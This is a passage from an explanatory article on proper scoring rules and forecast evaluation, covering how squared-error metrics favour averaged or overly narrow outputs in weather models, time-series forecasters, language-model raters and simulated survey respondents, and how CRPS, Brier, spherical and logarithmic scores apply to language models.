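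Sonny-ENS also illustrates how much the choice between one draw and an average matters. One day ahead, its ensemble mean had a root-mean-square error of 0.61 kelvins for surface temperature, compared with 0.85 for the mean of the physics-based ensemble. Its spread was, on average across variables, 0.99 times the error of its mean. If that ratio holds for surface temperature, a single run of Sonny-ENS has an error of about

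√(0.61² + (0.99 × 0.61)²) = 0.86 kelvins.

A benchmark that compared one run of the new model with the older ensemble's mean would show no improvement, even though the ensemble mean's error had fallen by 28%.

Weather researchers now commonly avoid that mismatch. *Xaurora* (2026) and *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) report both the fair CRPS and the error of the ensemble mean. *Kastor* (2026) reports the same two scores for models that imitate physical simulations, because ordinary root-mean-square error can keep improving as outputs get smoother.

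### Too much detail instead of too little

A model that no longer blurs can still produce unrealistic weather. CRPS usually scores each location separately, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring values are consistent with each other. In the storm example, a model could forecast a storm in each of the four areas independently, with a 25% chance each time. No forecast could get a better average CRPS in any area. Yet the model's maps would contain no storm 32% of the time and more than one storm 26% of the time, when there should always be exactly one.

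*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that models trained on CRPS alone have too much small-scale variation. The remedy was to add an energy score that compares the forecast's wave patterns with the real ones. Without the energy score, the error in long-term average surface temperature was 0.94 kelvins instead of 0.20, so the fault affected the simulated climate as well as the look of individual maps.

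GenCast has a related problem. Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon of the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology examined a year of its forecasts from 2021, focusing on wind energy at the height of the jet stream. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of their study, the spread of GenCast's ensemble grew realistically at large scales, but its forecasts became physically unrealistic below about 400 kilometres. At those scales, energy gradually increased during the forecast until it looked like random noise, while in physics-based models it drains away. The rotating and spreading parts of the wind also became equal in strength, as they are in pure noise.

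Kim suspected that the noise used in diffusion was leaving traces in the forecast. But diffusion can't be the whole explanation, because the team found the same flat pattern in AIFS-ENS, the operational version of ECMWF's CRPS-trained model. Both models start from random noise, and both scored well on CRPS despite the problem.

### Time series

Benchmarks for electricity demand, traffic and other time series also rely heavily on squared error. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, measured the drawbacks of this choice. They forecast seven series from each of nine real datasets from 1 to 200 steps ahead, which gave 12,600 comparisons.

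They measured realism by comparing the overall spread of a model's forecasts with that of the real outcomes. They sorted the forecasts and the outcomes separately, paired them by rank and averaged the differences. Even perfect forecasts of the mean fail this test when the future is uncertain, because they vary less than the outcomes, just as the films' mean ratings varied less than the individual ratings.

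Green and colleagues compared models that output one fixed forecast with generative models, from which they took either a single draw or the mean. Some models were direct, predicting all 200 steps at once, while others were recursive, predicting one step and using it as input for the next. The table shows how often each method came first, averaged over the nine real datasets and one simulated system:

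| Method | Lowest squared error | Closest overall spread |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, fixed forecast | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive, fixed forecast | 19% | 39% |
| Direct generative, mean | 19% | 2% |
| Direct generative, single draw | 0% | 49% |
| Recursive generative, mean | 1% | 0% |
| Recursive generative, single draw | 0% | 3% |

As expected, single draws never had the lowest squared error, because the mean of the same model's draws was also compared. The direct generative models could do well on either measure, depending on whether their draws were averaged or used singly. Their means had the lowest squared error in 19% of cases, and their single draws had the closest spread in 49%, more often than any other method. The share for single draws was 86% on one set of traffic data but zero on the weather data, where recursive fixed forecasts had the closest spread in 92% of cases.

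Green and colleagues also found that, among models whose squared error was within 5% of the best, the median improvement in realism was 17.3%. Across the datasets, the percentage gain in realism exceeded the percentage loss in accuracy in a median of 30.6% of cases. Since a 17.3% gain is larger than any loss of up to 5%, the first figure may cover only cases where a more realistic model came within 5% of the best, and the second may cover all cases. If so, choosing by squared error alone can discard a much more realistic model for a small gain in accuracy, but in most cases no model improved realism by a larger percentage than it lost in accuracy.

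The effect extends beyond the fairly simple models in the main experiment. Green and colleagues repeated the analysis with Chronos, Amazon's pretrained forecasting model, using individual draws and averages of several draws. The gain in realism exceeded the loss in accuracy in 32% of cases for exchange rates and 92% for Beijing air quality.

A forecast can match the overall spread without using its context. In the earlier test across many films, a model could ignore the title, draw from the ratings of all films together, and still match the overall spread perfectly. Squared error would reveal this, because the model's expected error would be 24, compared with 18 for a sampler that used the title correctly. Green and colleagues found the same weakness in their measure of realism, which barely changed when they shuffled the order of values within a series. With a measure that took order into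 account, the median gain within the 5% band was only 7%, and the gain exceeded the loss in accuracy in 10% of cases.

We should be similarly cautious about the success of recursive fixed forecasts. These models give one answer for each history, so they don't represent uncertainty about what happens next. Their forecasts can still vary enough between histories to match the overall spread. Green and colleagues therefore keep squared error as the main criterion. They recommend using realism to choose among nearly tied models, and checking that any stated probabilities are reliable and no vaguer than necessary.

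Very flat forecasts can also be correct. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found that pretrained models gave almost flat forecasts of hourly returns for 1,000 US shares. Most of the flatness disappeared when the same models predicted trading volume for those shares. Returns are much harder to predict, and the less a forecast correlates with the outcome, the less it should vary. With a correlation of 0.05, squared error is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is 5% of the outcome's.

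The models also ranked the shares poorly, which stretching the forecasts can't fix. When Wan and colleagues trained models only to maximise the correlation across shares, the rankings improved, but the forecasts became more than 20 times as variable as the real returns. Combining that aim with squared error nearly tripled the correlation while keeping the size of the forecasts close to that of the real returns.

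## Have such tests rewarded hedged answers from language models?

Averaging a language model's sampled answers lowers its squared error when it predicts ratings. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* showed this in 2024 by changing only how Google's PaLM-2 models produced a final answer. The models rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and the test measured the root-mean-square error between their ratings and human ones.

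The paper compared three ways of answering. The first, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at each step. The second samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. The third averages the same 16 answers, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

| PaLM-2 model | Most probable of 16 draws | Greedy decoding | Weighted mean of 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
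| Smallest | 1.448 | 1.078 | 1.028 |
| Middle | 1.019 | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| Largest | 0.989 | 0.628 | 0.610 |

The large gap between the first two methods is surprising, because both aim for the model's most probable answer. Greedy decoding is the fairer comparison for the mean. Averaging improved on greedy decoding by 0.050 for the smallest model but only 0.018 for the largest. The paper also tested predictions of star ratings for Amazon reviews, which it scored by absolute error, so it used the median of the draws. The gain on that task fell from 0.021 stars to 0.003. Larger models sometimes gave less varied answers, and when 16 draws nearly agree, their mean, median and most common value are almost the same.

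Answering with a random draw adds more error than these small gains suggest, because greedy decoding has already removed the randomness. If the largest model's draws had varied as much as the human scores did for similar pairs, a single draw would have had an error of about 0.86, or 1.41 times the error of the mean.

A middling answer can also have the best expected score when the model assigns it a lower probability than an extreme one. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a review a 30% chance of one star, a 30% chance of three and a 40% chance of five. The most probable answer, five, has an expected absolute error of 1.8 stars, compared with 1.4 for three.

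### Training models to give the average

Later methods built the average into training. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) deals with language models that grade other models' writing from 1 to 5. Developers usually train such a judge with the logarithmic score on its tokens, which gives no credit for a nearly correct grade. An earlier method, regression-aware fine-tuning, instead averages the five grades, weighted by the judge's probabilities, and penalises the squared distance between that average and the correct grade. TRACT extends this method by having the judge write out its reasoning before the grade.

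Without written reasoning, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model given the usual training had an average correlation of 0.488 with the correct grades across four test sets. Training on the mean raised it to 0.623. With reasoning, the figures were 0.557 and 0.650. These comparisons changed both the training and the final answer, which was the most probable grade after the usual training and the mean grade after training on the mean. The mean was of little use without training, since the original model's mean grade had a correlation of only 0.247. The training grades came from GPT-4, so the judges were partly learning to imitate its grading.

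The loss in this kind of training is the energy score with exponent 2, which ignores spread. It therefore doesn't reward the judge for hedging by narrowing its distribution, as squared error on single draws would, or for getting the spread right.

*RELISH* goes further and doesn't sample outputs at all. It adds a small network that reads a language model's internal state and outputs one number, with squared error as the training loss. It was tested with four language models on six datasets, which covered sentence similarity and the quality of translations and code. Across these tests, its correlation with the correct scores was 10.2% higher than that of regression-aware fine-tuning, and its error was 19.7% lower. A single best estimate is a reasonable goal for such tasks, but it can't show how much people's answers would vary.

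### What the accuracy of a digital twin measures

People also use language models to simulate survey respondents, and the spread of the answers often matters. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked it to answer new questions as that person would. The 19 studies involved 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

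Peng and colleagues mainly measured accuracy as one minus the average absolute error divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 has an accuracy of 0.833. They also measured the correlation across people for each outcome.

| Basis for the answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
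| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full personal data improved accuracy over demographics by only 0.002, which could easily be chance, but raised the correlation by more than a third. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test of the same panel on other questions, in which the twins' accuracy was 72%, or 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. This implies that people were about 82% accurate, although that figure may not apply to the new questions.

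If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1, a model that always answers 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average, so its accuracy on this measure is 0.75. A model that samples its answers faithfully from that same spread has an accuracy of only 0.667, because two independent draws are one third apart on average.

The measure also favours partial narrowing. If a model draws evenly from a middle section of the scale with width w, its expected accuracy is

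0.75 − w²/12.

A model that draws only from the middle half scores 0.729, higher than the faithful sampler, even though it never gives an answer in the outer quarters. On a seven-point scale with evenly spread answers, always choosing 4 scores 0.714 and the faithful sampler scores 0.619.

Real answers aren't spread so evenly, so we can't conclude that a constant midpoint would have matched the twins' 0.748. The median's advantage over a faithful sampler depends on the shape of the distribution. For a bell curve, the sampler's average absolute error is 1.41 times the median's, while for an even split like the film audience's the two are equal.

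An example from Peng and colleagues shows how a hedged answer can hide a real improvement. Two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics answers 3 for both and is off by one each time. A model with more information might answer 3 and 5, which is also off by one each time but correctly places the second person above the first. Similarly, on a question about feeling a lack of control, the full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

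Peng and colleagues ran the twins at a default temperature of 0.7 and also tried other settings and models. GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave the best results overall, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. This is consistent with how the scores are calculated, since random variation in the answers lowers both. A developer who chose the temperature by either score would therefore remove most of the variation that a faithful sampler needs.

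### Predicting a person and reproducing a population

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Whether this is a fault depends on what the twins are used for. Like the films' mean ratings, a set of best estimates varies less than the individual answers, because people about whom the model has the same information get the same estimate even if their answers differ.

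Those differences were large in the Columbia study. Peng and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, on as many as 650 people's answers to each question. Even with all the personal data, the method's predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with other people's answers. By the same rule as in weather forecasting, predictions with a correlation of 0.29 have the lowest squared error when they vary only 29% as much as people's answers. A good predictor of individuals would therefore have varied much less than people did on these questions, so the twins' narrow spread doesn't by itself show that they predicted individuals badly.

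Anyone who uses the twins as a sample of the public also needs the unpredictable differences. The model would have to draw each twin's answer from the range of answers that such a person might give. The simulated population would then have the right spread, but each twin would predict the person it represents less accurately.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of success in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also gave them surveys and economic games. In the latest revision of the paper, they use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each person. They report how often a simulation chose exactly the same answer as the person on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also compare the standard deviation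 of the simulated answers with that of the real ones.

| Source of the answers | Exact matches | Spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 0.70 |
| Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 0.87 |
| Boosted trees with survey answers and demographics | 72.6% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on demographics | 62.2% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 0.90 |
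| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

More information improved both measures, so accuracy about individuals and a realistic spread don't always conflict. A model that knows more about each person can give more varied answers without guessing. The boosted trees aren't language models and learned directly from other people's answers to the same questions. Their predictions were also narrower than the real answers, by about as much as those of Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys. With demographics alone, the spread for Opus 5.5 was much narrower, and the simulations matched people barely more often than the most common answer did, at 59.3%.

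The difference between the two goals is clearest when Park and colleagues compare the simulations with the public 2022 General Social Survey. The survey reproduced the population's answers better than the best Opus 5.5 simulation did. On 132 shared questions, its distribution of answers had an average total variation distance of 0.071 from the participants' answers, compared with 0.106 for the simulation. But the survey was much worse at predicting individuals. Predicting the survey's most common answer for every participant matched 56.3% of their answers, while the simulation matched 71.8%.

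The economic games show how a measure of individual error can favour a model that doesn't distinguish between people at all. Park and colleagues scored the games by average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the choices | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys | 0.29 |
| The participants' mean for each game | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 0.27 |
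| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on demographics | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on interviews and surveys | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The Qwen model trained on demographics gave every participant the same choice in all five games. The one trained with the interviews and surveys gave nearly everyone the same choice. A researcher who looked only at the error would prefer these two models, although they are useless for studying how people differ.

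These uniform choices didn't fall between the possible outcomes, as hedged answers would. In a game where players decide how much of their money to entrust to a stranger, the demographic version always sent everything, while people sent 68% on average. Absolute error favours the median over the mean, and the median can be at the end of the scale, so we shouldn't expect a model that does well on its metric to always give a middling answer.

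A narrow spread also causes problems for people who plan experiments with simulated participants. Researchers often express a treatment's effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups, so the effect looks too large if the spread is too small. In five social-science experiments, the effects in the best Opus 5.5 simulation were typically 4.9 times as large as in the human data, and the narrower spread accounted for about a third of the excess. For one experiment, the human results implied that a new study would need 145 people in each group, while the simulated results implied that it would need only eight.

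### Measuring the spread directly

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, compared whole distributions instead of individual answers. They ran nine published experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with 11 language models in place of people. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For single numbers, this is the measure that Green and colleagues used to compare the spread of time-series forecasts with that of real outcomes.

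The models often reproduced the direction of an experiment's effect, but they were worse at reproducing the distribution of people's answers. Qwen-72B, for example, got the direction right in seven of the nine experiments, with statistically significant results. Using LLaMA-70B as an example of a strong model, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the distance between its distribution and people's came from a wrong average and how much from a wrong spread. The spread accounted for more than 70% in four of the experiments. In one of these four, participants chose how much of a high-profit product to order. People's orders covered a wide range, while those of four of the strongest models were concentrated on a few values.

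Asking LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before answering changed the average of its answers more than their spread. This made its answers match people's better in some experiments and worse in others. Zhang and colleagues had another model grade these explanations and found that the match was usually worse where LLaMA-70B justified repeating the same decision from round to round. People change their orders after a bad day even when this doesn't improve their expected profit.

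In the stock-ordering experiments, the instructions may have contributed to the narrow spread. One prompt told the model to maximise its final balance and to think twice before each order. The human participants also had money at stake, but a model that is better at finding the most profitable order will give less varied answers. The narrow spread would then come from a failure to imitate people's mistakes rather than from hedging.

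Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings improved the match more consistently than asking for explanations. In some cases, an open model with adjusted settings did as well as a larger commercial one. The best temperature depends on the measure. Peng and colleagues got their best individual scores with no randomness in the answers, but a model scores worse on the Wasserstein distance if its answers vary less than people's do. Two researchers with the same model could reasonably choose different temperatures if one wanted to predict individuals and the other to simulate a market.

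### Language models as estimators of an average

If a researcher wants only a group's average answer, a simulation whose answers vary too little may be good enough, provided that their mean is right.

Across the 164 outcomes of the Columbia study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. This corresponds to a squared error of at least 0.352², or 0.124, in units of the variance of people's answers. The mean of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n in the same units, so on these questions the twins' mean was no more accurate than a survey of about eight people. Peng and colleagues put the equivalent survey size at roughly ten. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because most of the error comes from a bias they share.

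The simulations with interviews and surveys did better on the General Social Survey, where their averages were off by 0.16 standard deviations. By the same calculation, that accuracy is equivalent to surveying at most 39 people. The questions were different, and some may have appeared in the model's training data, so the two studies don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model or the interviews.

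Differences between averages may be more reliable than the averages, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. Zhang and colleagues therefore think language models can be useful for trying out theories before running an experiment with people. They advise against using the models as direct replacements for people when the result depends on the full range of behaviour. For example, a company that sets its stock levels by simulated demand needs to know how often demand will be unusually high, which it can't work out from a correct average alone.

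### Does the narrow spread come from the metric or the model?

For methods that predict ratings, the metric clearly shaped the answers. To reduce numerical error, their developers averaged the draws, trained on the mean or replaced the draws with a single number.

In two tests of simulated people, by contrast, the accuracy measures could not have narrowed the answers, because they played no part in producing them. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 without modifying it and scored its answers afterwards, and Park and colleagues did the same with Opus 5.5.

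Peng and colleagues suspect that the underlying model is responsible. They point out that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no personal data (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the real people (0.252). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an ideal predictor could produce the same pattern. When people are hard to predict, even the best individual estimates stay close to a common average and far from many of the actual answers.

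Park and colleagues have better evidence. They asked Opus 5.5 to answer 200 times with no information about the person, and on 83% of the questions it gave the same answer every time. A faithful sampler of the American public would have varied its answers on any question that divides people, so the narrowness is present even when there is no individual to predict. When they ran the simulations with interviews twice, the answers matched on 96% of questions, while people repeated their own answers 80% of the time. The narrowness also fits the earlier finding that OLMo-2 moved further from its target distributions at each stage of its training as an assistant.

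The spread that remained was also wider than squared error would favour. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation between people and the best Opus 5.5 simulations was about 0.64. If the simulations had been minimising squared error, their answers would have varied about 64% as much as people's, but they varied 87% as much. The comparison is approximate because 0.64 is an estimate of the correlation between underlying attitudes rather than between the answers themselves. Still, if squared error had determined the spread, we would expect it to be narrower.

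Metrics can still affect which models and settings people choose. In an earlier version of the study, Park and colleagues used GPT-4o. With demographic prompts, its answers had 94% of people's spread, compared with 70% for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 matched individuals more often with every kind of prompt, by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so a researcher who chose by exact matches would pick Opus 5.5 despite its narrower spread. The two versions used different prompting methods, so the difference in spread may not come from the models alone.

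The model's training and the way it produces answers seem to explain most of the narrow spread in simulated people's answers. The metric mainly affects whether researchers notice the narrow spread and which settings they keep. The studies don't show exactly how much each factor contributes. A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same people's answers, some with squared error on single draws and others with a strictly proper score, then compare the spread of many draws for each person.

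## Can proper scores be applied to what language models write?

An evaluator can score a language model's numerical answers by CRPS using only repeated draws. Choices from a short list are nearly as easy to score. Free text is much harder, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and two long texts almost never match exactly.

### Numerical forecasts

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, each of which combines a series of past values with a written explanation. In one task, the series shows withdrawals from a cash machine. According to the text, nobody will be able to use the machine during a certain period, which cannot be inferred from the past values alone. They used five versions of each task and took 25 independent forecasts of each version from every model.

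It scores these draws with a weighted form of CRPS called region-of-interest CRPS, or RCRPS:

RCRPS = α × [ (1/(2|I|)) Σ CRPS(Xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1/(2|J|)) Σ CRPS(Xⱼ, yⱼ) + β × CRPS(v(X), 0) ].

X is the model's forecast and y is what happened. The first sum covers the times I that the text is most relevant to, and the second covers all other times, J. Each set gets half the weight, however few times it contains. For example, if the cash machine is closed for two days out of ten, an error on a closed day counts four times as much as an error on an open day. When the text is equally relevant throughout, all times count equally. The factor α puts different tasks on a common scale.

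The last term penalises forecasts that break a limit stated in the text. The function v(X) is zero for a forecast that stays within the limit and positive for one that breaks it, and β is 10. Because this term is also a CRPS, occasional violations add little to it. CRPS(v(X), 0) is 10 if all of a model's forecasts break a limit by 10 units, but only 0.4 if a fifth of them do.

Apart from this term, the score treats each time separately, as the weather benchmarks treated each location. It is proper, but it can't measure whether a model's high values on one day go with high values on the next.

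One forecasting method in the benchmark asks a model to continue the series one value at a time. With Meta's Llama-3-70B, this method's average score rose from 0.236 to 0.539 after instruction tuning, the training that makes a raw text predictor follow instructions. Lower is better, so the tuned model did less than half as well. The effect varied between models:

| Model continuing the series | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
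|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.236 | 0.539 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.262 | 0.264 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.910 | 1.974 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 1.995 | 1.937 |

RCRPS rises both when forecasts are too narrow and when they are centred on the wrong values, so it doesn't show whether Llama's decline came from the same narrowing that instruction tuning caused in OLMo-2. The score also depended on the forecasting method. The same tuned Llama scored 0.286 when asked to write out a complete forecast in a fixed format. Williams and colleagues suggest that continuing a series suits a raw text predictor, while tuned models may be better at producing a required format.

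A few terrible forecasts can also decide a comparison. GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank across tasks than Llama-3.1-405B (4.4 against 4.5), but a much worse average score (0.274 against 0.159). Williams and colleagues had already capped the score at 5 for forecasts that missed by at least five times the range of the real values. The cap limits how much such forecasts affect the average, but it also means that even larger misses get the same score.

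More recent results on the benchmark depend heavily on how the language model is used. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a specialised time-series model to generate candidate forecasts and small language models to choose among them.

| Method | Average RCRPS |
|---|---|
| Chronos, without the text | 0.274 |
| TimesFM, without the text | 0.254 |
| A language model's favourite 25 of 64 forecasts | 0.256–0.292 |
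| Language model guides a step-by-step search | 0.245–0.264 |
| Qwen2.5-7B writes the forecast directly | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reasons, then writes the forecast | 0.220 |

Picking the 25 forecasts that the language model rated highest never improved on the time-series model that had proposed them, and in a test with Chronos and Qwen2.5-7B the results got worse as the pool of forecasts grew. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a larger pool contains more bad forecasts that the language model overrates. This selection can also change the spread of the forecasts, which would show up in CRPS but not in a score for the single best forecast.

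The best result, 0.220, depended on the choice of language model and the relevance of the text. With three other small language models, the same reasoning method did 27% to 134% worse than TimesFM did without the text. Mixing irrelevant sentences from other tasks into the explanations raised the method's error by about 29%, compared with 2% for the guided search. We also shouldn't rank these results directly against the 0.159 for Llama-3.1-405B, because a large Chronos model scored 0.326 in the original paper and 0.274 in this one.

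Further training can help as well as harm. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write extra input series for a forecasting model. The trained models consistently beat their original versions on Context is Key, although they had never trained on it.

A model could still score well mainly because of general forecasting skill, not because it used the text. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) checked this on a different test set by giving models the explanation that belonged to another series. Models did no better with the swapped text than with no text, so any benefit from the correct text came from its content. The same control would show whether a simulated film audience ignored the title.

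Not all new benchmarks measure spread. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a successor to Context is Key, reports CRPS alongside two point errors and ranks forecasters separately on points and distributions. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tests more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but reports a scaled absolute error. When the models also received structured information about relevant events, the OpenAI model's error fell by 40.7% and the Anthropic model's by 29.6%. These are large gains, but absolute error rewards forecasting the median, so they don't show whether the models' uncertainty was realistic.

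### Sampled choices and stated distributions

When a language model chooses from a short list, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) did this with models that choose between a target, a competitor and a distractor, then used the counts to work out how probable people's choices were under each model. The counts only estimate a model's probabilities, so the method carries that uncertainty into the score and ranks one model above another only when the difference is credible.

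The alternative is to ask the model for percentages and score those. Suppose a model correctly writes that half of the film audience will answer 2 and half will answer 8, but always answers 2 when asked for a single rating. On the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better, its stated distribution averages 0.5 and its sampled answers average 1. Both scores are correct, because one grades the stated percentages and the other grades the sampled ratings. A studio that uses the percentages has a perfect forecast, but if it simulates a thousand viewers by asking for single ratings, every rating will be 2.

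Meister and colleagues and Jang and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in their survey experiments. GPT-4 and GPT-4o described the distribution of people's answers better than they sampled from it. A good score for stated percentages is therefore no evidence that simulated answers will have the right spread.

A stated distribution is itself sampled text, so it can change from one request to the next. Suppose the correct distribution is an even split between ratings of 2 and 8. If a model states 30% for 2 and 70% for 8 half the time, and the reverse the other half, its expected Brier score is 0.58. Averaging the stated distributions gives the correct split and an expected score of 0.5. Averaging is safe here because it combines probabilities rather than ratings.

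Stated distributions become impractical when an answer has several parts. If a forecast covers ten days and each day has ten possible levels, there are ten billion possible sequences, and a model can't write a probability for each. It could give separate percentages for each day, but unlike sampled sequences, these wouldn't show whether a busy Monday makes a busy Tuesday more likely.

An evaluator can also measure how closely a model's statement matches its own draws. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the necessary correction for a related problem, comparing a confidence estimate s with the share of k sampled answers that are correct. If the true success rate is μ and the observed share is m, then

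E[(s − m)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/k.

As with plug-in scores, the last term comes from random variation in the draws. With a success rate of 70% and ten draws, even a perfect confidence estimate has an expected squared gap of 0.021. Subtracting m(1 − m)/(k − 1) removes this excess on average. The correction is the same for every confidence estimate tested on the same draws, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

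The same formula works for the film ratings if s is the stated share of 2s and m is the observed share. For the model that states 50% and always answers 2, the gap is 0.25 and the correction is zero. A small gap would show only that the model's samples match its stated distribution, which could still be wrong.

### Perplexity

If the evaluator can read a model's token probabilities, the logarithmic score works for text of any length. Suppose a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the logarithmic score is −log 0.1 = 2.30.

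Perplexity is the usual way to report this score. It averages the logarithmic score over the tokens and then reverses the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) log P(text)),

where T is the number of tokens. In this example it is about 2.15, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.15 tokens at each step. Perplexity rewards honest probabilities just as the logarithmic score does, provided that every model is tested on the same texts, split into tokens in the same way. But if another model divided the same answer into two tokens and also gave it a probability of 0.1, its perplexity would be 3.16. The total logarithmic score is a fairer comparison between models that split text differently.

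Other strictly proper scores can't be calculated exactly for whole texts. The Brier score, for example, requires summing the squared probabilities of every possible text. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, note that modern vocabularies contain well over 100,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts. The logarithmic score avoids this sum because it is local, meaning that it needs only the probability of the text a person wrote.

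Many commercial models don't reveal that probability. *CxMP* (2026), a test of linguistic understanding, compares the probabilities that models give to two sentences. GPT-5's probabilities weren't directly accessible, so it was prompted to choose the more likely sentence instead. As with survey answers, the model's response can differ from its actual distribution.

The logarithmic score also treats paraphrases as different outcomes. Suppose the film audience writes reviews, half positive and half negative, with each opinion worded in 20 equally common ways. The best possible expected score is log 2 + log 20 = 3.69, and about four-fifths of this comes from the choice of words. One model writes 90% positive reviews but gets the frequencies of the wordings right within each opinion. Another writes the right share of positive reviews but gives 95% of its probability to half of the wordings of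 each opinion. The first model's divergence from the audience is 0.51 and the second's is 0.83, so the model with the wrong share of positive reviews gets the better logarithmic score.

This is reasonable if the goal is to imitate how people write, but not if the studio only wants to know what people think. Researchers who measure language models' uncertainty face the same problem. Aichberger and colleagues describe one response, semantic entropy, which uses a second model to group sampled answers by meaning before calculating the uncertainty. An evaluator could likewise group the reviews and score the probabilities of the groups. The probability of one sentence isn't enough, because the evaluator would have to add the probabilities of all its paraphrases. In practice, the group probabilities have to be estimated from repeated draws.

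### Training with other proper scores

The Brier score is impractical to calculate for a whole text but easy to calculate for the next token, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a model gets every next-token distribution right, it also gets the distribution of whole texts right. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) used token-level scoring to train language models without the logarithmic score. They tried the Brier score and the spherical score, P(y)/√(Σ P(i)²), which divides the probability of the correct token by the length of the vector of token probabilities. Higher spherical scores are better. In the film example, the faithful sampler has an expected spherical score of 0.71, the committed model 0.5 and the hedger 0.

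Translation and summarisation models trained from scratch with the logarithmic score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets. The spherical score came second and the Brier score last. The settings had been developed for the logarithmic score, which may explain part of the difference.

The alternatives did better when Shao and colleagues used them only for the final stage of training. They tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B to follow instructions and tested it on four translation tasks using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The average BLEU rose from 17.6 with the logarithmic score to 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score. For LLaMA-13B, it rose from 20.7 to 22.4 with the Brier score and 22.1 with the spherical score.

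These gains don't show that the models' distributions improved. The translations came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable output instead of drawing one at random, so BLEU was applied to something close to a point answer. In another experiment, with a smaller translation model, final training with either the Brier or the spherical score improved both of these scores and also BLEU, but made the logarithmic score much worse. The same distribution is ideal under all three proper scores, but an imperfect model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

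Rare tokens may be part of the reason. In an example from the 2024 paper, one of 100 options has a probability of 90.1% and each of the others has 0.1%. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, a model that gives the common option 100% has an expected score of 0.802, compared with 0.812 for the true distribution. Under the logarithmic score, the same model's expected penalty is infinite. Training with the Brier score therefore penalizes a model only slightly for ruling out unlikely words. Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell too low, which improved translations in a test with limited training data.

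Later results are mixed. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with Brier training, using Mauve, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of human ones. On Wikipedia text, the small model OPT-125M scored 0.83 when trained with the logarithmic score and 0.71 with Brier training (higher is better). Unlike BLEU, Mauve depends on the variety of the texts as well as their quality, so this result is more relevant to whether a model can reproduce a distribution.

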